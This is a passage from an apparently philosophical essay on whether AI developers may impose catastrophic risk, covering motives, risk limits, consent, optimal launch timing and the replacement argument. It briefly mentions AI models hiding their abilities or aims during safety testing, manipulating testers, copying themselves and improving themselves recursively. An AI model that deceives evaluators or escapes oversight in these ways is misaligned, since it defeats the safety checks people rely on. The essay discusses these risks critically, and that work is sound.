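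FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends the doctrine against this charge by distinguishing types of act from tokens, which are particular instances of a type. On one natural way of applying the distinction, the question is whether a type of act, such as bombing a factory to stop arms production, can serve a sufficiently good end with the harm as a side effect. One pilot's private hopes don't affect the answer. On this version both leaders get the same answer, because the same cures could justify the same training run. Some defenders concede less. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Aquinas' view that what a person intends determines what kind of act it is. Even on that view, seeking knowledge and seeking cures are both good kinds of act, so each leader would still have to show that the benefits were in proportion to the danger.

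People should also be cautious when judging what someone intended. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. A critic who says that AI companies are deliberately risking extinction may therefore mean that the risk is disproportionate, and it would be clearer to argue that directly.

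### Motives that change an act's effects

In his 2011 book *Motive and Rightness*, the philosopher Steven Sverdlik defends the claim that motives themselves can matter. Pendergraft explains in a review of the book that, on this view, at least one act would be permissible from one motive but wrong from another, because of the difference in motive. For example, refusing to shake someone's hand may be permissible if you refuse because you have a cold, but wrong if you refuse because you are a racist.

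Sverdlik explains this through consequences. A motive can affect how someone carries out an act and how other people respond to it. A killer who wants revenge will generally do different damage from one who wants money. So a perfectly concealed motive, which affects neither the person's actions nor anyone's response, can't make the act right or wrong. Sverdlik admits this is awkward, since it means racism would stop making the refusal wrong if the racist hid it well enough.

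So if our two leaders keep their motives to themselves, Sverdlik's theory doesn't distinguish between them either. If they announce their motives, people may react differently to each leader. Some patients would be glad that a company was working on their behalf, and many people would resent being put in danger for someone's fascination. Those feelings matter, but very little compared with millions of cures or a catastrophe.

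Motives matter more outside the thought experiment, where they affect decisions. A leader who wants to cure disease might give more computing power to medical research than one driven by curiosity, who might spend it on whatever looked most interesting. This difference in how computing power is used could matter morally. Outsiders can check for it by looking at how much of a company's computing power goes to medicine and whether the company turns down profitable work that would delay its medical research.

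Most of Sverdlik's examples involve a bad motive that makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. He also thinks that a good motive can create an obligation. Someone might be obliged to take a walk with a friend because the friend would especially appreciate the friendliness behind it. Pendergraft isn't convinced, and suggests that the obligation comes from the friendship. Even if Sverdlik is right, the walk was harmless, so friendliness didn't have to outweigh any danger. A good motive might make a borderline act permissible by improving its effects, but it would have to improve them a great deal to offset a serious risk to many lives.

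### If caring were enough

The theory most favourable to the leaders is Michael Slote's agent-based virtue ethics, set out in *Morals from Motives* (2001). In this theory, the moral status of an act derives entirely from the inner life of the person who does it. Slote's rule, quoted in a review of the book by Athanassoulis (2002), is that an act is morally acceptable if and only if it comes from good motivation involving benevolence or caring, or at least doesn't come from bad motivation involving malice or "indifference to humanity".

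Here the two leaders could get different verdicts, so the same training run could be permissible at one company and wrong at the other. The leader who wants to cure disease seems to pass. The curious leader might pass too, since people can love discovery and still care about others. But a leader who believed the work might kill everyone, and gave this no weight because the science was so interesting, would look indifferent to humanity.

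*Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* sets out the main objection to theories of this kind. If virtuous motives are enough to make an act right, people with virtuous motives can never act wrongly. But a doctor who put an untested medicine in a town's water supply out of compassion would still be acting wrongly. These theories also have trouble with people who do the right thing for bad reasons. In an example from Ramon Das, a man saves a drowning child purely because he wants to impress the child's mother and sleep with her. His motives are deplorable, but surely he was right to save the child.

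Another philosopher, Daniel Doviak, tried to repair the theory by scoring the motives behind each act. Each virtue the act expresses gets a score between 0 and 1, and each vice a score between 0 and −1. A donor who gives to charity with 0.5 of benevolence and −0.4 of unhealthy pride scores 0.1 in total. The right act is the available one with the highest total. This method can handle mixed motives like the leaders', and it may explain why the man should save the child, if leaving the child to drown would express something even worse. But *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* describes a thief, Larry, whose only available options are to steal from envy or from boredom. Boredom is the less vicious motive, so the theory implies that Larry ought to steal from boredom. Similarly, reckless development could count as right for a leader who saw no other option and found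 a slightly better motive for it.

A better defence of Slote is that people who really care also try to find out what their actions will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* notes that virtuous people have to be mindful of consequences, because otherwise they would be reckless and short-sighted. On this view, the doctor who contaminated the water supply wasn't truly benevolent, and neither is a leader who longs to cure cancer but doesn't investigate whether the models might kill the people they are meant to help. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory much less attractive to the leaders, because their compassion would justify nothing until they had examined the risks as carefully as anyone else would have to.

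A caring leader may study the evidence diligently and still get it wrong. Slote's theory seems to make that leader's act acceptable, while others would call it a wrong act by a good person. *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011) argues that Slote doesn't provide an account of right action, if "right" means permissible or obligatory. If so, his theory may be more useful for deciding how much to blame the leader than for deciding whether the work was permissible.

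The theory would also be a strange way to make the decision. In *Agent-based theories of right action*, Cox (2006) argues that if an act is right, it must be permissible to choose it by thinking about what makes it right. On an agent-based theory, that would mean thinking about one's own virtue. But caring for other people means paying attention to their needs, and Cox calls the habit of focusing on one's own goodness instead of those needs "moral narcissism". A leader deciding whether to approve a training run would learn nothing about its safety by checking whether they cared enough about the sick.

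Athanassoulis raises a further problem about justice. A teacher who feels very sorry for a student about to fail must still give the mark the work deserves. People can have rights against someone regardless of how that person feels about them. If members of the public have a right not to face certain dangers without their agreement, a leader doesn't cancel that right by caring about them deeply.

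Other agent-based theories avoid some of these difficulties. Linda Zagzebski defines a wrong act as one that a virtuous person characteristically would not do, whatever the actual agent's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this lets her distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. But her definition again gives the two leaders the same verdict, because a virtuous person in their position would either approve the training run or refuse it.

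### Curiosity and the limits of free inquiry

Curiosity could justify research because the researcher enjoys finding things out, or because everyone else may gain from the knowledge. These reasons are easy to confuse.

Hinton's love of discovery explains why he kept working, but his enjoyment isn't a large enough benefit to justify endangering other people. The enjoyment is a real benefit, and Ross counted both pleasure and knowledge as good in themselves. But only the few people who make a discovery get the pleasure of making it, and a highly capable model could endanger everybody. No one would let a driver speed through a town because driving fast was the great joy of the driver's life, and a more refined pleasure doesn't justify putting others at greater risk.

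Knowledge is a stronger reason because everyone can share it. Some philosophers hold that the desire for new knowledge is also good in itself. According to Pendergraft, Sverdlik disagrees because desires are meant to change the world, and the value is in the changed world. On either view, knowledge is worth having no matter who discovers it. If our two leaders would learn the same things about intelligence, the curious one can't claim a larger benefit for having wanted the knowledge more.

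Waiting also does less harm when the goal is knowledge than when it is medicine. A patient who dies next year gains nothing from a cure that arrives the year after, but a truth about how minds work can normally still be discovered in twenty years. People who die in the meantime will never learn it, and the researcher who hoped to be first may lose the chance. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn it at all. So the value of knowledge is usually a stronger reason to do the research eventually than to do it now, before anyone knows how to do it safely.

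A defender of curiosity might answer that scientists need freedom to follow questions wherever they lead. Nobody can predict which research will matter, and authorities have often suppressed ideas that later proved correct. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, takes this freedom seriously but argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that it has limits. He begins with Mill's defence of liberty, which rests on people's freedom to pursue their own good in their own way. Free inquiry is valuable partly because it serves that deeper freedom, so researchers can't simply appeal to free inquiry when their work threatens other people's freedom to pursue their own good.

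Kitcher's main example is research into whether some races, or one of the sexes, are naturally less able than others. He argues that prejudice leads people to overrate evidence for such claims. If the research supported the claims, it would further harm people who already suffer discrimination, and if it refuted them, those people would gain little. He thinks that under those conditions researchers have a moral duty not to pursue the question. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban the research, partly because a ban could encourage people to believe the authorities were hiding an uncomfortable truth.

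The harm in Kitcher's example comes from what people believe after reading the results. Research on advanced AI can create the danger directly, because developers find out what a more capable model can do by building one. In one respect, this makes a limit easier to justify. Chemists may study how a poison gas spreads, but their freedom of inquiry doesn't entitle them to test it upwind of a town. In another respect, a limit is harder to justify, because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a rule against research with any imaginable danger would stop a great deal of harmless science. Kitcher's argument supports restraint only where there are good grounds to expect serious harm.

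A leader motivated only by curiosity about intelligence could hold off on building more capable models and still spend many years studying existing ones, since nobody can yet fully explain how they work. Curiosity alone therefore doesn't explain why the next model has to be more powerful, unless the leader is curious about what a more powerful model would do.

### What a mission has to get right

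The wish to cure disease is a better candidate for a justification because cures would benefit other people, and delay would reduce that benefit. Amodei's father died only a few years before doctors could cure his illness. If AI could bring forward similar advances for many diseases, slowing it down would mean that people die who could have been saved, and anyone who wants developers to stop has to take those deaths into account.

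But if the two companies would produce the same cures at the same risk, the lives saved count equally in favour of the curious leader's work. The curious leader could make the same argument about curing disease, and it would be just as good. The mission can help to justify the work only if the assumptions behind it are true.

The argument from saving patients assumes that more capable general-purpose models would produce cures that safer tools could not, or would produce them much sooner. It also assumes that the company can keep the danger low enough for those cures to be worth it. Compassion cannot settle how low that is, or the separate question of whether people must first agree to bear the risk. If safer, specialised systems would find most of the cures almost as quickly, the wish to save patients would be a reason to build those systems instead of the more dangerous ones.

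A leader may also hold false beliefs for good reasons. Suppose the best evidence indicated that a training run was very safe, but it went disastrously wrong. Some philosophers would say that the leader acted permissibly, given what anyone could have known. Others would say that the act was wrong but the leader had an excuse. Our two leaders have the same evidence, so on either view both acted permissibly or both acted wrongly, though their motives might affect how much blame they deserve. Better evidence that the cures are coming and that the models are under control would help the leader with the mission, but the curious leader would be equally entitled to rely on it.

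## How much risk may a developer impose on people who have not agreed to it?

Neither the curious leader nor the one who wants to cure disease has asked the public for permission. Both expose other people to a chance of harm, which is called risk imposition whether or not the harm occurs.

A risk can be wrong to take even if it turns out well. *Risk Ethics* describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse. If acts are judged purely by their results, the engineer was right if the bridge holds, but the engineer had to decide before knowing the result. Developers have released dozens of frontier models without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence about how dangerous those models were, but it doesn't show that the developers knew enough at the time to justify releasing them.

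People constantly impose small risks on each other, by driving to work or cooking in a block of flats, and few people think they should stop. So a developer needs to know how large a risk is too large, and whether that limit depends on the consent of the people exposed.

### The taxi and the rising bridge

Häggström begins his case against the developers with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four of you, so you would say no.

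Häggström compares the taxi driver's case with Sam Altman's decision in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences, all of which he thinks gave Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver had. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Second, far more is at stake, since a model might benefit many millions of people but might also kill eight billion. Third, the driver at least asked permission, which Altman did not.

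The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than Häggström suggests. The jump is absurd because five minutes is worth so little, but a 1% risk might be worth taking if one of the passengers were bleeding to death. He can fairly say that no single product is worth a 1% risk to everyone, because most people could manage with the previous model for another year. A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases will answer that each release is a step towards a much bigger benefit, but that leader then has to count the risk of all the steps as well.

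### How small is small enough?

Häggström accepts that no one can reduce risk to zero. If the chance of a fatal crash were 10⁻³⁰ (a decimal point followed by 29 zeros and a 1), he would let the driver go ahead. He argues that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore be above 10⁻³⁰.

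Häggström then considers a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Either everyone would die or no one would, and 8,000 is the average over a very large number of such gambles. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity is standard practice in professional risk analysis, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains.

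Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 expected deaths serious weight, but he doesn't conclude that a one-in-a-million risk is forbidden, because this kind of calculation becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven should outweigh every earthly consideration, and decision theorists still disagree about what is wrong with arguments of this form. Counting future generations makes the difficulty worse. On one conservative estimate, 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk would mean ten billion expected deaths. If people might also settle other galaxies, some estimates are so large that even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths, and by that standard even crossing a street would be wrong.

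This uncertainty supports the developers' case only if the risk is tiny. At 10%, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and taking a one-in-ten chance seriously doesn't require an unusual theory of probability.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unusual in having named a limit. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

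Häggström treats Aaronson's 2% as a general limit below which the risk of extinction does not justify halting AI development. Aaronson does hope, as Häggström notes, that AI will save people from other dangers, but he defines the 2% as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. He says "curiosity and wonder" are a central part of why he wants the technology.

A 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson may be willing to run that risk himself to learn the true theory of quantum gravity, but that doesn't settle how much risk he may impose on people who would rather not know. The Faust parameter clearly states how much risk someone would personally accept, but it doesn't set a limit that everyone has reason to accept. Aaronson doesn't claim much authority for the number, and in *Quips are what I've got* he says he has no belief system with which to decide whether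 AI progress should pause.

### How risks add up

Even someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction has to say whether it applies to each AI release or to all of them together. Häggström points out that if the risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7, and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases at that risk, humanity would probably be extinct.

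If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18% after ten releases and first exceeds one half at 35 (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.507). To keep the total risk for 35 releases down to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each one to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

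The risks from successive releases are probably not independent. Suppose developers' alignment methods either work on every model or fail on every model, and there is a 2% chance that they fail. If a failure would show up in the first release, the total risk stays at 2% however many releases follow. Developers may also learn from each model how to make the next one safer. But later models will be more capable, so a method that works for the first twenty could fail on the next. The true total could be well above or below 51%.

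A limit on extinction risk has to cover all releases by all developers, because each release adds to the same overall risk. A company could keep the risk from each of its own models under 2% while the industry's combined risk is far higher. To keep the whole industry under a limit, somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, and nobody does this.

### Who has to prove what

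Häggström says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this estimate. But he argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model, even if the people exposed to it can't prove that it will cause a disaster.

By this standard, OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 was premature. In its technical report, OpenAI considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this and that fully understanding the risks would need further research, but released the model anyway. The judgement was apparently right, but "probably" is a weak assurance when the danger is to everyone.

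Developers may object that nobody could meet this burden of proof. Häggström himself argues that safety tests can't meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face, and people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after their release. A sufficiently clever model might also hide its abilities or aims during testing. Developers can trust the results only if they already know the model isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

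Häggström asks developers to show that the risk is small, not that it is zero. This would amount to a ban only if they could never show it, and tests aren't the only possible evidence. Developers might one day understand a model's inner workings well enough to check its aims directly. Their inability to do so now suggests that the burden is heavy, but it hardly excuses them from meeting it.

A better objection is that caution can also do great harm. Aaronson gives the example of activists in the 1970s and 1980s who were certain they were saving the world by opposing nuclear power. In his account, their demands for ever more safety drove up its cost, which made countries burn more fossil fuel and helped cause climate change. Even if he overstates their influence, anyone who wants to stop a technology should consider what people will suffer without it. The comparison is a weaker guide to extinction,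 because nobody would be left to learn from the accident and build something safer, as engineers could after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that modern technology had given people the power to end human life altogether, which older moral theories never had to address. He concluded that no one may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, whatever the odds seem to be.

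Jonas allowed other gambles, such as people risking their own lives or, sometimes, a political leader risking a nation's survival to save it from something intolerable. But he thought people could justify such a stake only to avert a terrible evil, never to make life better, because people can live without the greatest good. He also held that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

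Cures and discoveries are improvements, however great, so Jonas's principle counts against both leaders. It would count against them even if everyone on Earth had agreed to the risk, because Jonas denied that humanity has a right to commit suicide.

If Jonas's ban covers any chance of extinction, it forbids almost everything, just as a ban on all risk would forbid crossing the street. If it covers only a serious chance, someone still has to decide what counts as serious. Developers could also invoke his exception for averting evil by arguing that AI is needed to protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

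Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examines this defence by comparing the one-off danger of launching superintelligence with the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than another year of waiting would add. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". So even someone who cares only about preventing extinction might accept more than a tiny risk from AI. But this defence depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence, so a leader can't make it simply by pointing to cures. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger gambles, which suggests that a leader's own hope of a longer life is a poor guide to what is good for humanity.

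### Can eight billion people consent?

Doctors handle risk by asking for the patient's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, researchers adopted this requirement in reaction to abuses. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential".

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that informed consent can be extended to large projects. Häggström draws on Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) to set out a dilemma. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal stops a project, so no project affecting many people could go ahead. If people don't have a veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, someone who votes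 against superintelligence and loses will have to live with it.

Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper he suggests democratic elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for much more, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so even a landslide in a US election fought entirely over AI would leave most of the people at risk without a say. A treaty would include more countries, though some of the governments signing it would not have been elected. A world referendum would be fairest, but none has ever been held.

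Majorities impose risks on minorities when they approve roads and power stations. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) offers a theory of when this is acceptable. It starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something stronger overrides it. Hansson thinks a fair social system of risk-taking can override this right if the system works to the advantage of the person exposed. In traffic, for example, drivers endanger each other, but they all get to drive and are all bound by the same rules.

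Frontier AI isn't yet much like traffic, because most people can't impose a comparable risk on the developers in return, and whether they gain will depend on who can afford the cures. But companies and governments could meet Hansson's test without getting everyone's consent. They would need to set common safety rules for all developers and provide some assurance that the benefits will reach the people who bear the danger.

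Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends listing who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. AI company leaders hold all three roles. They would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but sharing the risk doesn't give them permission to impose it on others.

Critics ask what gave OpenAI the right to release its models. Aaronson responds by asking what gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody held a vote on those either, but societies could see what cars did and then introduce speed limits and seat belts. The lack of consent mattered less because societies survived their mistakes and could correct them.

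### The cost of waiting

Restraint could also lead to deaths that more capable AI might have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

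His calculations count only people who are already alive, and measure how long and how well they live. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine permanently gives them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately gives a longer average life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the probability of disaster. This is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

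Developers could also wait while safety improves, and Bostrom asks how long they should. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But in his model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have lived on after a launch, so the loss is also about two points. In the simplest version of the model, the best time to launch is after only eight months.

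A more elaborate version values future years a little less than present ones, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and treats each additional year of life as worth slightly less than the one before. For a starting risk of 20%, it gives these results:

| How much of the risk safety work removes each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | 20% |
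| 1% | 4 days | 20% |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.3% |

Waits are short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. In the middle row, launching at the model's optimal time carries a more than one-in-six chance of killing everyone.

That result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own daily figure. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a few years' delay. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the first year of waiting in the example loses only about 0.6 percentage points and still gains two. In the simplest version of the model, the best wait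 would then be about eleven years instead of eight months, or somewhat less, since the people now alive would die faster as they aged. People would still die during a delay, but Bostrom's model greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides only for themselves, while a developer who launches decides for everyone, and people's interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and healthy people lose less by waiting. A risk that is sensible for someone of eighty may be a terrible one for a child of eight.

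In comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want things besides long and pleasant lives, such as for the world not to end. He argued that the analysis lets a social planner decide when to build superintelligence without considering people's own wishes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

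Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restriction to living people as the whole truth about ethics. He was working out what one reasonable viewpoint implies, and he thinks governments in practice care far more about living citizens than about people in future millennia. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

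Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question crazy. Bostrom can reply that he analysed what would benefit people and left open who should decide. That is a fair defence, but it means a developer can't use the paper as permission to impose the risk.

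Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would nevertheless cite it as a general case for speed. He seems to have been right to worry, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the analysis in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

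### When the experts disagree about the odds

If the risk is close to zero, most of these views allow the work to continue. Aaronson would accept it, and under Bostrom's model it would be best to launch at once. Häggström would still want a substantial benefit to justify 8,000 expected deaths, and he would want the developer to show that the risk was that low.

A 2% risk is the most Aaronson would accept. In Bostrom's model, the optimal delay at that level of risk is a few months at most. Jonas would forbid taking the risk unless doing so averted a comparable danger.

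Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk for the next decade above 10%, a level at which nearly everyone would stop. Häggström and Jonas would stop, and 10% is five times Aaronson's limit. Altman has called a 10% risk by the end of the decade unacceptable. Going ahead after a short wait is still the best choice only in Bostrom's model. A leader who believes such an estimate and keeps building therefore needs either an argument like Bostrom's or the claim that others would impose the same risk anyway.

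Leaders can't rely only on the most reassuring expert, because that expert may be wrong. Suppose a leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is practically zero, and a 20% chance that Hubinger's figure of 10% is right. The combined risk is 0.2 × 10%, which is 2%. To get well below Aaronson's limit, the leader would need to be considerably more confident in the sceptics and have good reasons for that confidence.

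Amodei's view is harder to classify because he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If he is right, the estimates above 10% may describe careless development better than careful development. Häggström's standard would then require Amodei to show that Anthropic is developing AI carefully and that this makes the risk very small.

### Training, internal use or release

Häggström asks developers to show that a model is safe before they deploy it. He also notes that employees have to use a model to test it. If it were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers could become its first victims before it was deployed. To be safe, they would need to know that it lacked this ability before running the tests meant to detect it.

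Bostrom favors a later pause. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before putting it into full use. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, because researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions instead of guessing from weaker ones. In one of his scenarios, an existing system carries a 20% risk, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

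This advice assumes that developers can control the system while they study it. If they can, training it may be fairly safe, and the main danger comes with full use. Otherwise, building it already exposes people to that danger.

The point at which a developer must stop therefore depends on the kind of harm. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, release matters most, because that is when they get access. Recursive self-improvement, Hubinger's main fear, could happen entirely inside a company, so a developer would have to show that the risk is small before letting a model do AI research on its own. Training can also be dangerous if the model can reach the internet or other outside systems. A developer could still train a model in strict isolation if it had good evidence that the isolation would contain a model that capable.

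## If someone else would build it anyway, is it still wrong to build it?

In May 2023, after quitting Google, Geoffrey Hinton said he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton called this an excuse, but company leaders use the same reasoning as a justification, as Sam Altman did when he proposed a rival to Google's AI work in 2015.

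Whether a rival really would step in is a separate question of fact. Suppose for now that one would. The replacement argument then has five steps:

1. If this company doesn't build a certain model, a rival will build an equally dangerous one at about the same time.
2. The public will therefore be in as much danger if the company refuses as if it goes ahead.
3. Endangering people is wrong only if it leaves them in more danger than they would otherwise have faced.
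4. Nothing else about building the model is wrong.
5. So the company may build it.

Step 3 is the controversial one if we grant the claim about how the rival would behave. Its standard for judging a dangerous act is the act's counterfactual difference, the gap between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened if the agent had not. Step 4 is needed because a company might also wrong people in ways unrelated to the danger, such as by lying to its staff.

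Leaders often add that the rival would be more reckless. If so, the public is safer when the more careful company builds the model, and refusing would do harm.

### George's job offer

The best-known example of this stronger argument is the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a chemist called George. It appears in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the 1973 book Williams wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to someone with no such scruples who would probably pursue the research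 with greater zeal. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly because he is alarmed by that zeal.

Williams thought utilitarians would find it obvious that George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would probably go more slowly. He disagreed. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility, whereas he believed that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments that his life is about. Expecting him to drop it because a stranger's ambitions have changed the calculation is, Williams wrote, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he meant that George's actions come from his own convictions.

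Williams didn't think people should always refuse in such cases. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captive villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams supposed that Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious. He also thought it misleading to say that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, since Pedro has intentions of his own.

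A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals is closer to George than to Jim in two respects, though it would presumably prefer to be compared with Jim. Jim knows that he will save nineteen people, and the captives are begging him to accept. The good that a careful developer does by staying in the race is much less certain, and the people it puts at risk haven't asked it to go ahead.

Integrity helps explain why a researcher like Jacob Coxon might resign even if a keener colleague takes over the work. It is less useful for criticising leaders who don't object to the work. Demis Hassabis has devoted much of his life to building AI, so an appeal to his deepest commitments could even support continuing. Critics who think the work is wrong need a reason based on the danger to other people, which applies whatever the developer cares about.

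### Glover on side effects

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, defended a consequentialist answer, one that judges acts by their outcomes. He began with a weapons scientist who says, truthfully, that someone else would do the research otherwise. Glover recognized that the same defence would cover hired killers and police torturers, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. He still accepted that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome, but he doubted that this is true as often as people claim.

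A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may have less interest in doing. Refusing on principle can also make colleagues think less of weapons work, whereas being rejected for the job does not. The scientist who refuses can campaign against the weapons without looking hypocritical. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep up a pretence every day, and Glover thought such dishonesty was hard to confine to one part of life.

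Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called them spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. The founding of AI companies looks similar, since distrust of one company has repeatedly led people to found another. A founder who considers only whether a rival would have trained the same model overlooks the competitors that others may start in response to the new company.

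Glover admitted that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. He contrasted this scientist with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, whose choices could influence many others. The heads of frontier developers are much more like Russell, since investors, employees and governments watch what they do. So on Glover's view, a junior engineer can use the replacement argument more easily than a chief executive.

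Glover was less sympathetic to people who refuse in order to keep their own hands clean. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that this kind of purity may harm others. He recalled a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about an old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out by an onion, the only thing she ever gave to a beggar, when other sinners grab hold to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover's objection is fair against someone who cares mainly about being blameless, but weaker against someone who refuses because the people at risk have a right not to be endangered.

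### Harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) gave a case that counts against step 3. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If acts were wrong only when they made things worse, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

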